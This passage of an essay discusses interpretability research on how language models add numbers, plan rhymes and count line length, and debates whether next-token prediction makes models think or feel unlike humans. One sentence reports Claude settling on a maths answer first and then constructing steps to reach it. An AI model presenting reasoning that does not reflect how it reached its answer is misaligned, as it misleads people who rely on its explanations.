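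Other studies found more of the schoolbook method inside the networks. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) divides that method into four steps: add the digits in each column, check which sums reach 10, work out where to carry a 1, and add it. The paper found all four in small networks that had learned addition from examples, but the networks handled the columns in parallel instead of working from right to left. Its evidence for larger language models was only suggestive.

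*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested whether a language model adds each column of digits separately. While the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, the experiment replaced the activity of its units-digit circuit with activity from 347 + 415 = 762. The answer should have become 582 if that circuit also controlled carrying, because 7 + 5 carries a ten, or 572 if it controlled only the last digit. The results suggested that the circuits work largely independently and that the model handles carrying somewhere else. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that a simple classifier could read information about carrying from the activations in one model's middle layers, with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19.

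Whether these models add "like a person" depends on how closely we look. They keep track of digits and carries, as a pupil does in written addition, but they do many of the steps at once. Claude also makes a rough estimate, which isn't part of the written method but resembles what many people do in their heads when they estimate an answer and then check the last digit.

According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of Anthropic's research, Claude chooses a rhyme before composing the line that leads to it. Human songwriters often do the same. In a maths example, Claude settled on the answer first and then found steps that would lead there, as students sometimes do. Claude had been through post-training, so these examples don't show that prediction alone produced either habit.

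### How a system is trained and how it thinks

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander argues that people confuse the process that shaped a system with the thoughts it has afterwards. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring genes that led to survival and reproduction. But someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy.

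Alexander compares human learning to the training of AI models. Evolution couldn't put everything a person needs to know into the genome, so it produced brains that learn, partly by predicting what the senses will report. Similarly, AI companies couldn't write down everything a model needs to know, so they built networks that learn by predicting tokens. In both cases, he argues, learning produces knowledge and methods that needn't look like prediction from the inside.

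Alexander's main example is deciding where to end a line of text, which really is a next-token prediction task. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. A single number that rises with each character would be too imprecise for the network to use, and a separate signal for each of a hundred positions would be wasteful. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude represents the count as a position on a curve winding through six dimensions, and compares it with the length of the line by rotating the curve. Alexander points out that you couldn't discover this by asking Claude. He also cites research on brain cells that track location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity, which people don't notice either.

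The example is a good answer to the claim that a model can't be thinking because it only predicts the next token. It gives less support to his suggestion that the knowledge and methods inside people and models both look like "good, normal thinking." Two systems can both be stranger than their training task suggests and still be unlike each other. He calls token prediction a close but not exact analogue of what the brain does, and expects the resulting algorithms to differ somewhat.

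McCoy and colleagues also compare training with evolution, but they emphasise the traces it leaves. Our ancestors' bodies evolved for walking on four legs, so walking on two makes us prone to back pain. This is compatible with Alexander's argument, because a model may decode a message with a real method for shifting letters and fall back on likely sentences only when that method is unreliable.

### From a different task to a different mind

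Alexander's argument also weakens Yudkowsky's. If we can learn little about how a system thinks from its training task, we can't infer that it thinks differently because its task is different. Yudkowsky's premises are true if "harder than being human" means, as he later explained, that human ability isn't enough for the task. The weak point is the step from those premises to the conclusion that the system thinks differently from a human.

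Different tasks can have the same solution. A customer checking a bill and a model predicting its total can both add up the prices. The small networks that learned to add used column sums and carries, as people do, without being taught that method.

Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. Of the two networks that learned Rule 54, one relied on the shapes that the rule tends to produce, while the other, which could write out intermediate rows, probably applied the rule itself. We couldn't have predicted from the task alone which method a network would use.

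The task's greater difficulty matters only if a model becomes good enough to encounter it. A model could use human methods wherever they work and need others only where people fail. The English reading studies partly fit this description, since models became more like readers as their predictions improved, up to a point, and then became less like them. We would expect roughly this pattern if training doesn't stop at the human level, and it is the best support here for Yudkowsky's conclusion.

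But the difference between the models and the readers seems to have come from the models' knowledge of rare words and exact memory of earlier text. Both result from the amount of training data and the design of transformers, and someone who knew about those could have predicted the difference without asking whether prediction is harder than being human. Comparing how people and models learn and remember is therefore a better way to argue that their minds differ than comparing how hard their tasks are. Yudkowsky mentioned differences in learning only in passing, when he set aside the ways that gradient descent differs from natural selection.

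A model that writes like a person doesn't necessarily think like one, because training rewards the right probabilities, whatever steps produce them. That is a good reason to doubt that a model is a copy of a human mind, but we can't infer from it which parts will differ or by how much.

### Motives

If a model isn't a copy of a human mind, human-like text alone doesn't show that it has human motives. A base model that continues a story with "I'm frightened, please don't leave" has given a high probability to what a frightened character would say. It could do that without being frightened, just as an actress can play a jealous wife without being jealous. But this doesn't show that the model's motives are alien, or that it has any. Many different internal arrangements could give the same next-token probabilities, including some with nothing we would call a motive. Post-training can also change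 how a model behaves, so an assistant's motives, if it has them, needn't come from pretraining. To learn whether a model has motives and what they are, researchers would have to study what it does across many situations and what happens inside it.
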